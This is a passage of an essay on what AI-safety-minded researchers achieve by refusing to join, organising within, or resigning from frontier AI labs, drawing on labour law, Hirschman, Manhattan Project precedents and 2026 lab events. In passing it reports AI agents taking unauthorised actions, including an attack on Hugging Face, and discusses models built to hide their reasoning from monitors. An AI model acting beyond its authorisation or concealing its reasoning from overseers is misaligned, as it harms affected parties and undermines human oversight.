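His reply depends on what the other developers would do, and a company that would stop may claim otherwise to discourage its rivals. His reply also matters less when the people choosing are recruits. A lab determined to race still needs staff, so recruits who refuse to work there may slow it down even if its leaders don't change their minds.

### When only some people refuse

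Take the earlier example of a lab with 100 posts and 120 applicants, of whom 60 are careful and 60 careless. Suppose the lab chooses among them at random, each careless employee adds 1 unit of risk, and each careful one adds 0.8. If some of the careful people refuse to apply, the average results are:

| Careful people who refuse | Careful staff | Careless staff | Empty posts | Units of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
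| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| 15 | 43 | 57 | 0 | 91.4 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 92 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 84 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The first 20 refusals raise the risk, because the lab still fills every post but has fewer careful staff. After that, each refusal leaves a post empty, and the risk falls below its original level once 23 people refuse.

This resembles Regan's example of the buttons. A careful person who wants to lower the risk should apply if no one else is refusing, but should refuse if the other 59 all are. Everybody can therefore be making the best choice given what the others are doing, while the risk stays at 90 instead of 60. By Regan's method, a group of 15 people willing to cooperate should all apply, but a group of 30 should all refuse. The argument from correlated choices gives the same answers, so a researcher who expects only a few others to reason the same way can't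 use it to justify refusing.

Like Carlsmith's determined racers, the careless applicants won't change their minds, whatever the careful people decide. Even so, the risk falls by a third if enough careful people refuse. The drop would be smaller if the lab could attract more applicants by raising pay. If each careful employee lowered the risk instead of adding to it, as a good safety researcher might, no number of refusals would help.

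Researchers who can't tell how many others would refuse could sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed. They would have to set the number carefully, because in this example a pledge that took effect at 30 signatures would reduce the risk, but one that did so at 20 would do more harm than no pledge.

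## Can employees change a lab from the inside?

An employee who thinks a lab is taking too many risks can leave or push for change from inside. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had switched to lorries. A lab could similarly face less pressure to reduce its risks if its most worried researchers keep resigning.

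But Hirschman also thought that voice works better when people can leave. Suppose ten researchers want a lab to spend $50 million on extra testing, and losing all ten would cost it $100 million. If executives see a 30% chance that the ten will leave, refusing has an expected cost of $30 million, which is less than the price of the tests. If they see a 60% chance, the expected cost rises to $60 million, and paying for the tests is cheaper. Savings and a rival's job offer make the threat more believable. The researchers must also be willing to stay if they get what they want, because the lab gains nothing by agreeing if they will leave anyway.

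### Google and the Pentagon

In 2018 Google was supplying the American military's Project Maven with AI that picked out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract the following year, and published principles that ruled out AI weapons.

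The signatories made up less than 5% of the workforce, so staff don't always need a majority to change a company's decision. But giving way cost Google little. Executives had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, although the company hoped for larger military deals later. A lab whose staff objected to its next flagship model would have far more to lose by giving in to them.

The protest changed what Google did for several years, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the Pentagon from getting what it wanted. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports that the project has enabled 20 people to do targeting work that previously took 2,000. Google dropped its promise about weapons in 2025. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that DeepMind workers in Britain voted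 to unionise in May 2026 in an attempt to stop the company providing AI for military use.

### The staff who brought Sam Altman back

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so they could have left almost immediately. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman, also signed the letter. Altman was back in charge five days after he was fired.

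No other group of AI staff has won as much as quickly as OpenAI's employees did, and they used their power against the directors whose job was to restrain the company. Three board members who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later described a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AI.

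The board never said it had fired Altman over safety, so the signatories weren't necessarily asking for less caution. Many may have thought the directors incompetent or feared the company would collapse. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Whatever the signatories' reasons, researchers who give staff more power can't assume their colleagues will use it to slow AI down.

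### Two open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter about the "right to warn". The Spokesman-Review reported that the signatories included people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they focus on illegal acts and many AI risks weren't yet regulated.

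They wanted companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish people for it.
2. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would support a culture of open criticism.
4. Companies would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

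OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial (Stars and Stripes, 2024), but it made no commitments in that reply. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that bans frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it doesn't give staff a general right to tell journalists or outside researchers about such dangers. The law covers part of what the 13 had asked for, though many other people had campaigned for similar protections.

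*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, had far more support. Over 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it at its launch, and more than 1,300 had by September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they had asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Some reports overstated this request. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

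Nobody had to defy an employer to sign the letter, whose signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Management's agreement made the letter more persuasive to politicians, but also made it a poor test of whether staff can make executives do something they don't want to do.

By early September OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to researchers' growing concern, but the companies also had to deal with the incidents themselves. On 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. The heads of the main labs endorsed a slowdown only in mid-September, after Coxon's resignation drew worldwide attention.

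### The case for organising

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in late 2026 that worried staff should borrow the methods of the labour movement. They wouldn't need a formal union. He thinks American law would already protect two OpenAI employees who called themselves a research council and made demands together. A formal union needs a majority of workers to support it in a secret ballot. The company then has to bargain with it, but the union has less freedom to campaign on matters unrelated to work.

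Alexander's case rests mainly on how hard top researchers are to replace. Striking baristas need the law's help because a coffee chain can easily replace them, but a lab would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out. He suggests that staff could demand outside evaluators by a fixed date, fair procedures for dismissals, or information about how the company divides its computing power between safety and other work. Even staff who trust their executives might want to organise, because a company's promises are more believable when somebody inside can make trouble if it breaks them.

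His most ambitious idea is that workers could make agreements their employers can't. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer, a model that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The researchers object that nobody could monitor it properly. Altman replies that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. The OpenAI group then asks the Anthropic group whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried. If they would, neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead by building one.

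This could solve the prisoner's dilemma between those two labs, but it wouldn't bind Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Alexander accepts this, but hopes such a deal could become a standard for the industry or a starting point for governments.

Organisers would also have to overcome tech workers' habit of staying out of unions. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes Silicon Valley's white-collar workers as largely detached from organised labour, although AI is giving them new reasons to join. Alexander expects fear of automation to attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction. But those colleagues might settle for job guarantees and leave others to press the safety demands.

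The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the main attempt so far. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) says it began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Alexander says it supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more. Neither account reports that it has organized a strike, reached an agreement with a lab or changed a policy.

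### What the law protects

Alexander is right about the basic protection. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected seven non-union workers who were fired for walking out of a freezing machine shop.

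The act doesn't protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, and the courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. Many senior researchers lead teams, so the people a lab would find hardest to replace may have the least protection.

The act doesn't cover every cause either. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to hand out a newsletter about the minimum wage and other political questions, but it said some causes have too little to do with people's interests as employees to be protected. Demands about safety staffing or whistleblowers are probably protected. A strike against looped transformers because they might endanger humanity may not be, and Alexander concedes that employees would then lose their protection against dismissal. The act also doesn't generally protect people who disclose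 trade secrets.

If staff strike over pay or ordinary working conditions, the company can't fire them for it but can hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers who offer to return are normally entitled to suitable vacancies as they arise, contrary to Alexander's claim that the company can fire them because their jobs are full. The usual remedy for an illegal dismissal is reinstatement and back pay, but the case often takes a long time, so the remedy may come too late to affect the model in dispute.

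The argument about rival labs is weaker. The Irish Times article cites two people with knowledge of the matter who say the companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to slow down. Unions have more freedom because federal law exempts much of their activity from antitrust rules. But in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court limited the exemption to unions that act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union lost the exemption because it had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out their competitors.

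If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged an agreement between their staffs, a court could treat it as an agreement between the two companies. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal. He would welcome the attempt anyway, because the publicity would help and a court case might not end before human-level AI arrives. A researcher who would have to defend that case might disagree.

### Do labs give way to criticism?

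Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks critics have achieved a lot with modest effort. He says this is because many people inside the AI companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid that staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep them and hire others.

One of his examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been promoting privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have sought to halt a model's training, and only through one court in Washington. The government would have had to prove an imminent risk, and any order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the language on state laws.

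By Wiblin's account, however, the proposed changes would still not let a state halt dangerous training, which was his main objection. The example shows that Anthropic will make some concessions under pressure, but not that it feared losing recruits, because politicians and outside commentators could also have damaged its plans. Better evidence on recruitment comes from Amodei's claim that rivals become more interested in a safety practice when candidates mention it while turning down their offers.

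Internal warnings can also fail. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees identified the right problem early enough and used the proper channel, but still didn't change the decision.

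### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and had been trying to get labs to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

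On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

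The researchers say they never received a written explanation. They gave their own accounts in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and took out sensitive details before sharing anything |
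| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking the story and say it damaged their work on an agreement between companies. Greenblatt denies being the source.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said that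 using the messaging app Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the email account was not in itself a problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the breach was. Its secrecy may be normal for a personnel matter, but it would also protect the company if the real reason was weak. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes a similar dispute from April 2024, when the company reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov for leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment.

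The dismissals could silence other staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules have a reason to avoid all of them. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. He lost his job about three weeks later. He told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups.

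OpenAI responded to the three researchers' letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that a research leader told staff the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning visible and bringing in outside evaluators. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it named METR as one of its assessors. Before the dismissals, Altman had already promised to admit evaluators, so the letter may only have made that promise harder to break.

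### When one more signature matters

Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A lab can quickly fire three people, but it would struggle to fire 394. Each extra signature makes the other signers a little safer, and may also bring the group to the size at which management has to respond.

Suppose executives will give way if at least 200 employees sign a letter threatening to leave. One more signature changes their decision only if exactly 199 other people sign. An employee who thinks the number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the decision. If organisers have good evidence that narrows the range to between 190 and 209, the chance rises to 1 in 20. Once well over 200 people have signed, another signature adds little except insurance against people changing their minds.

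Early signatures can matter by persuading others to sign. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will act alone, another will act once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person acts, the next follows, and eventually all 100 join in. But if the person who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, the first person acts and nobody follows, even though the crowd's opinions are almost the same.

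A short list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that few colleagues agree. At a lab, one person willing to sign second could lead many more to sign. Organisers can reduce the danger to early signers by collecting names privately and publishing them only when they have enough.

There is no known number of employees who must join a demand to delay a model for it to succeed. Unions can have a clear threshold. One Meta employee told Bansal that organisers in London needed only 500 people to sign up for the company to recognise their union. Google gave up a small contract when less than 5% of staff objected, while OpenAI's directors faced losing nearly all the company's staff. A few employees might be enough if only they know how to train the next model and executives believe they would leave.

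## What does leaving a lab achieve?

When a researcher resigns, the lab loses their work, and they lose whatever influence they had inside the lab. The public may learn something the lab had kept quiet. Colleagues and possible recruits may also take the resignation as a sign that something is wrong.

The lost work matters most when the person is hard to replace or leaves with many others. Whether losing it makes the world safer depends on the person's job. Losing a pretraining researcher may slow the lab's next model slightly, while losing a safety researcher may mean the lab builds the model just as quickly but tests it less well. If either researcher joins a rival, that lab gains the work the first one lost.

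People lose the most influence by leaving a lab if executives consult them or if few of their colleagues share their worries. Some have very little to lose. Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening carefully to everyone, saying they agreed and then doing nothing. New York Magazine interviewed him and seven others who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) retold the interviews for Chinese readers.

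A researcher who leaves a lab can tell the public most when they know something outsiders don't and are free to say it. They have to say it soon, because knowledge of a lab's models and plans goes out of date within months.

A resignation is more convincing than a complaint because the researcher gives something up. Someone who gives up a large salary and leaves the industry probably means what they say, whereas someone who moves to a better-paid job at a rival might have gone anyway. Even so, a single resignation is weak evidence about a large lab. Suppose two labs each employ 1,000 researchers, and 0.5% resign in protest each year at the careful lab and 2% at the careless one. That is an average of five protest resignations a year at the careful lab and 20 at the careless one. Both will almost certainly have at least one, so hearing about one does little to tell them apart. The number of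 resignations and the reasons people give are much more informative.

### The physicist who left Los Alamos

The best-known precedent is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, for moral reasons. He had started bomb research in England in 1939 because he feared Germany would get the bomb first, and arrived at the project's Los Alamos laboratory in January 1944.

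Rotblat's reason for being there was gone within a year. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr talked to Rotblat about the arms race that might follow the war. In October James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told him that according to intelligence reports the Germans weren't working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave.

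Rotblat told the story 40 years later in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). An extract, which the Nuclear Museum publishes as *Rotblat Account*, describes how security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could easily disprove this, but the head of intelligence still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

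His departure achieved almost nothing at the time. The Americans tested a bomb less than seven months later. He gave up any chance to argue his case inside the project. The public didn't hear about his departure, and most of his colleagues didn't know it was a protest.

Rotblat achieved much more afterwards. He moved into medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed the danger of nuclear weapons. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But some of the physicists he met at Pugwash had stayed on the Manhattan Project, so leaving early wasn't necessary for this work.

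Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, and he wondered why they stayed once that fear had gone. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. But by Rotblat's account, most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

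### The physicists who stayed and petitioned

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to start work on the bomb, stayed on the project and objected. In June 1945 he and several colleagues in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which proposed demonstrating the bomb to Japan before using it. Four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, rejected the idea. Szilard and 69 co-signers then argued in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) that the country couldn't justify atomic attacks on Japan before publishing detailed surrender terms and giving the Japanese a chance to accept them.

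Truman never saw the petition. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that Groves didn't send it to the secretary of war until August, and an assistant filed it as secret. The military had already stopped people circulating it at Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller gave up collecting signatures after Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Few of the signers continued in weapons work after the war, because many failed to get security clearance and others still objected to the weapons.

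While the bomb was secret, petitioning therefore achieved no more than leaving. The scientists were far more successful once the public knew about it. A bill introduced in October 1945 would have given the military a share in controlling atomic energy and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how scientists at the four main sites organised against it and agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and a rival bill designed to prevent military control became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The scientists also wanted international control of atomic weapons, but they didn't get it.

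Staying gave these scientists contacts and standing that helped their campaign. Garisto notes that the wartime laboratories had connected researchers more closely than ever before. But the same people had built the bombs that devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Rotblat had to hide his reasons, whereas a lab researcher can post theirs online on the day they resign. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, so its staff couldn't leave for a more careful one. Rotblat also left after learning that the rival he feared had stopped trying to build a bomb, while OpenAI and Anthropic still have strong competitors. Szilard wanted to influence how a government used a finished weapon, but researchers who fear losing control of AI think building it could itself cause the disaster, so they have to object before it exists.

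### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 many people who left OpenAI couldn't speak freely either. Since at least 2019 the company had required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused when he left in April 2024, and he gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. OpenAI dropped the practice after her report in May, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

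This is the clearest case of a resignation that told the public something new, because other people could check what he revealed. It also made later resignations more informative. Before then, nobody could assume that people who left OpenAI without criticizing it had been content there, since some may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in the same month. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Leike complained that the company had been putting new products ahead of its safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power but, according to later reporting, never delivered it. By late August, Fortune had named eight more people who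 had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The following January, Fortune (2025) reported that another researcher, Steven Adler, had quit and accused the labs of taking a risky gamble with humanity.

The departures weakened safety work at OpenAI, but some of that work continued elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic, as did Jeff Wu after six years at OpenAI. Wu later left Anthropic too. On his account, each company had found its own reason to keep building more powerful AI. He told New York Magazine that OpenAI played down the worst risks because it expected AI to bring enormous benefits, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but needed to believe that its competitors were evil.

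### Different reasons for leaving

The people who resigned publicly in 2026 didn't all object to the same thing. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in a letter that the world was "in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that he hadn't said specifically why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week, objected specifically to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. She argued that selling advertising based on the medical fears and relationship troubles people confide to the chatbot would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate its users.

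Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI after it made a deal with the Pentagon, although Gizmodo quotes her as saying she had deep respect for Altman and was proud of what they had built.

David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current rules for handling dangerous abilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear, though extinction wasn't his main concern. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that an ordinary human mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

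OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. But Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism substantial and correct. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called iterative deployment a massive success, and argued that if making models much larger has become too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. thezvi, who collected these reactions, thinks the safety culture Robinson wants would be a great improvement but still wouldn't be enough for superintelligence.

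Robinson's criticism is valuable because he knows in detail how OpenAI prepares a launch. His complaint about the pace resembles Leike's, which suggests that the departures of 2024 didn't change the company's priorities for long. But Robinson also led the writing of Astra's safety report, which thezvi considers full of alarming evidence for a careful reader. His replacement might write less candid reports.

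### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation in early September drew far more attention than any of these. He was 27 and had spent three years in pretraining, first at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic, which he joined in May 2026. He told New York Magazine that the job had at first felt like other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Later he became frightened by the abilities he expected in the next models. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and supervise the work, but he thought a coming generation of models might produce equally good ideas without them.

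He made up his mind after discussing plans for the coming year with Anthropic's research leadership. By his account, some people in that conversation no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation. He had always assumed that society would take the problem seriously as superintelligence approached.

Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, but for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a private company should not take that gamble alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon claimed neither company's safety work could withstand the pressure to compete, not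 that the work was fake.

He had worked at both labs, so he could compare them, although he had been at Anthropic for only four months. His judgement of what "many" people at OpenAI believed is also an impression that outsiders cannot check.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic gave some of the best support for Coxon's claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. Marks was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

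Nobody could dismiss Hubinger and Marks as disgruntled former employees, and both had reason to avoid embarrassing their employer. But Hubinger's estimate is only a personal judgement, and it wasn't especially new. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent saw a 10% chance of an extinction-scale catastrophe caused by losing control of AI. The admission that Anthropic had no plan was more useful, because Hubinger is in a position to know.

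### What did it cause?

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within a week, Amodei and Altman both endorsed a slowdown. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited Coxon with drawing attention to AI safety. By 2 October, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, was describing a revolt led by elite researchers. Bilal Chughtai also left Google DeepMind in September, so the departures weren't confined to the two companies Coxon had criticised.

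Thezvi calls Coxon the tipping point of a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden an opinion discover that others share it, and each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Robinson wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues", which is consistent with a cascade, but he might have resigned anyway.

The order of events doesn't settle the matter, because much of the pressure came before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* later that month. By the time he resigned, more than 1,300 people had signed it and both companies had paused some of their work. Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slowdown. Coxon thought incidents like the attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible. He may only have sped up by a few weeks something that was already coming.

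Dated records from inside the companies would be the best evidence. If Amodei wrote most of his essay before Coxon's posts, the resignation can't have affected his argument much, though it may have affected when he published it. Messages between the labs could show whether talks about slowing down began or sped up that week. Measuring the effect on colleagues and recruits would require weekly figures for resignations and rejected job offers before and after the posts. Interviews could also help, but people are often unsure what changed their minds.

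The February resignations are a rough comparison for Coxon's. Sharma and Hitzig spoke out before the summer's incidents, and no slowdown followed. Later in February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. This suggests that the incidents made companies and the public much more willing to listen to Coxon. But the incidents may not explain all of the difference, because Coxon made a clearer accusation about extinction than Sharma had, and Hitzig had written about something else.

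### Should worried staff quit?

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings and believed whatever let him continue the research he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would deal with it in time.

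If researchers at the labs are making the same mistake, they will overestimate the good they do by staying. The warning is reasonable, but Bengio was a university professor when he deceived himself, so people can make this mistake without a lab salary, and resigning may not correct it. Coxon gave a more specific reason for doubt. He said that staying at a lab is one way to cope with feeling powerless, because people who can watch the next model being trained feel involved and therefore a little safer. They can feel this way without having any say in what happens.

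Kokotajlo, who argues for leaving, had often heard people at OpenAI and Anthropic say that they would first build up power and credibility and then use them to do good, for example by supporting regulation. He calls this a moral debt. A lab takes risks now and promises to make up for them later, but it has an excuse to postpone repayment for as long as it has competitors. An employee who stays to help repay the debt could therefore wait indefinitely while making the company stronger.

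The strongest case for staying is that the replacement may care less about the risk. If a worried researcher who checks models before release resigns, the lab may appoint somebody who approves them more readily. A researcher who leaves also loses access to the newest models, the computing power and the people who make decisions. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was now nothing, and asking who would protect him. An insider can also be more useful to the public than an outsider. Hubinger could say what Anthropic lacked because he was still running its alignment research, and he will know if the lab fills that gap.

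Bengio's appeal is most likely to persuade people who care about safety, and a lab that loses them may become less careful without becoming much slower. This problem is smallest when the person leaving is a capabilities researcher worried about AI risk, because the lab loses skilled work on making models more powerful, though it also loses someone who might have objected to a reckless project.

Staying is much more useful if people do something with their position. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Scott Alexander says the argument about quitting is unresolved, but that it put him in touch with organisers on both sides. He proposes that staff organise and threaten to strike, which works only if they are still employed. This proposal also gives staff who stay a reply to Kokotajlo, since they could make a lab keep its promises by a fixed date. Coxon's appeal to lab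 researchers was closer to Alexander's proposal than to Bengio's appeal, since he asked them to call for different conditions rather than to resign.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin supports both resigning publicly and staying to apply pressure, because he thinks the companies are afraid of losing talent. If he is right, each public resignation makes the remaining researchers' threats to leave more believable. But it also leaves fewer people to make those threats, and a lab might find it easier to ignore five worried researchers than 50.

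Leaving a lab doesn't always end a researcher's access to it permanently. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, later founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit how AI companies make decisions and to test their systems. He doesn't want the companies to assess themselves. METR already has evaluators inside Anthropic. A researcher who joins METR or an organisation like AVERI could keep some of an insider's knowledge while speaking more freely than an employee. But the labs still decide whom to admit, and a former employee who has publicly denounced a lab may have trouble getting back in.

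## How should a researcher judge their own case?

Whether to join, stay at or leave a lab depends on estimates that a researcher usually has to make alone, such as how careful the lab is and who would replace them. There is little evidence to base these estimates on, and joining or staying comes with a large salary. People in that position tend to interpret the evidence in their own favour, even when they are trying to be fair.

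### How interests bend judgement

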